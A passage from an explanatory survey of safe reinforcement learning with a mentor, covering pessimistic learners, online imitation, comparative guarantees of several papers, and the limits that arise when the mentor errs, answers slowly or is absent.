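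Their safety proof reverses the argument about the ledge. For any catastrophe that has not yet happened, there is a possible environment that matches the real one until the catastrophe happens and then gives no reward from then on. The learner cannot rule this environment out, because it fits everything the learner has experienced. If β is high enough, the learner always takes this environment into account and expects no benefit from causing the catastrophe. Nobody has to define the catastrophe for the learner, but its models must be complex enough to detect it.

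The learner may have to be extremely pessimistic. Suppose its prior gives the true environment a weight of 0.001 and its catastrophic twin a hundredth of that. To guarantee with 99% probability that the learner never causes the catastrophe on its own initiative, its models must cover 99.99999% of its belief. The reward guarantee holds only in the limit, and the computation is intractable except for very simple sets of models.

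| Work | States | What the helper must provide | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaut and colleagues | Infinitely many, with a distance between them | Actions from a policy in a known, learnable class | Average regret against the mentor and rate of questions approach zero |
| Kosoy | Finite | Safe actions, and sometimes the best one | Average regret against the best policy approaches zero |
| Maillard and colleagues | Finite | Samples of what a chosen policy would do | Regret of order √T, but linear in the worst case |
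| Cohen and Hutter | The whole history, with no fixed structure | Actions from a policy the learner considers possible | Matches the mentor in the limit and probably causes no new kind of catastrophe |

The last guarantee compares the learner with the mentor starting from the learner's current state. Without the separate safety theorem, a robot stranded below the ledge would therefore count as a success.

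An imitator gives up the chance to beat the mentor, but stays closer to the mentor's behaviour. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) proves that if an event would be unlikely with the mentor always in charge, its probability also has an upper limit with the imitator in charge. The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any credible model of the mentor gives it, and the remaining probability is its chance of asking for help. If one model gives left 70% and right 30%, and another gives each 50%, the imitator goes left 50% of the time, goes right 30% of the time and asks for help 20% of the time. In a simulated travel agency, it asked about 490 times in 32,768 steps, averaged over 20 runs, and never lost a client.

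### Is a mentor a safe policy in another form?

There is a good case that assuming a mentor amounts to assuming a safe initial policy. A learner that asks at every step is running the mentor's policy, so it has a safe policy from the first step. Cohen and Hutter say that the mentor may be a known safe policy that someone wants to improve. In one respect the assumption is stronger than a safe initial policy, because the mentor must give good advice in any state where the learner might ask. For example, the crawling policy was safe from the dock but not from near the ledge, so it would be a poor mentor there.

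However, the learner never receives the mentor's policy, so it cannot simulate the mentor, calculate the mentor's expected cost or find out what the mentor would do in a different situation. OptPess-LP must be given both the policy and its cost, whereas a mentor only has to respond to the situation at hand. A skilled driver can do this without being able to write down a rule. Kosoy argues for human involvement because much human knowledge is intuitive and hard to formalise.

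With a mentor, nobody has to write down a safe policy, but somebody must still know how to act safely. The learner also has to determine when it can stop asking the mentor. OptPess-LP doesn't have this problem, because the only drawback of running its known safe policy is lower reward.

### When the mentor errs, is slow or is absent

A learner with no regret can be just as dangerous as its mentor, because a learner that matches its mentor also matches the mentor's failures. Even a tiny risk at each step adds up over a long run. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that it may be better to avoid a high-stakes application if no almost perfectly safe mentor exists for it.

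The learner can also draw the wrong conclusion from a mentor's mistake. Suppose Kosoy's mentor carelessly drives onto an icy ramp and happens not to skid. Under every hypothesis, the mentor never takes a ruinous action, so the learner discards all the hypotheses in which the ramp is dangerous, including the true one. It may then drive onto the ramp too. Cohen and Hutter's guarantee has a similar limit, because it covers only events that have never happened before. Once the mentor has caused such an event, the guarantee no longer rules out the learner causing it again.

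Asking the mentor to act is still safer than asking the mentor to veto the learner's actions. Cohen and Hutter point out that a mentor might never take a complicated and dangerous sequence of actions by accident, yet fail to recognise the danger when the learner begins one.

In the algorithm of Plaut and colleagues, the learner can act before hearing the answers to its random questions, because they serve only to improve later predictions. In an unfamiliar state, it needs the answer before it acts, so a slow answer matters more. The parcel robot can stop and wait, but a van travelling at 10 metres per second covers 20 metres while its mentor thinks for two seconds, and an unstable system gets further out of control with every step of delay. Such machines need a backup controller to keep them safe while they wait, so they still rely on the assumption that the mentor was supposed to replace.

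The mentor also has to stay available throughout a run of fixed length, because the learner keeps asking random questions at the same rate until the end, on about 3% of steps in the one-dimensional example. Longer runs need a lower rate, but that is the only sense in which the learner becomes more self-sufficient. At ten seconds per answer, the mentor would need nearly 90 hours to answer 32,000 questions.

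If nobody answers in an unfamiliar state, the learner has to guess, as in "Heaven or Hell". It may also fail to notice that it should ask. The theorem assumes that the learner can measure distances between states perfectly, but reliably detecting unfamiliar situations is still an open problem.

Help that comes after a mistake has the same limits as a reset. In *When to Ask for Help* (2022), a learner can ask for an intervention after entering an irreversible state, such as when a robot arm has pushed an object out of reach. For learners without a mentor, Plaut and colleagues suggest studying how to learn from experiences that are bad but not catastrophic, as people do when food poisoning makes them more careful about what they eat.
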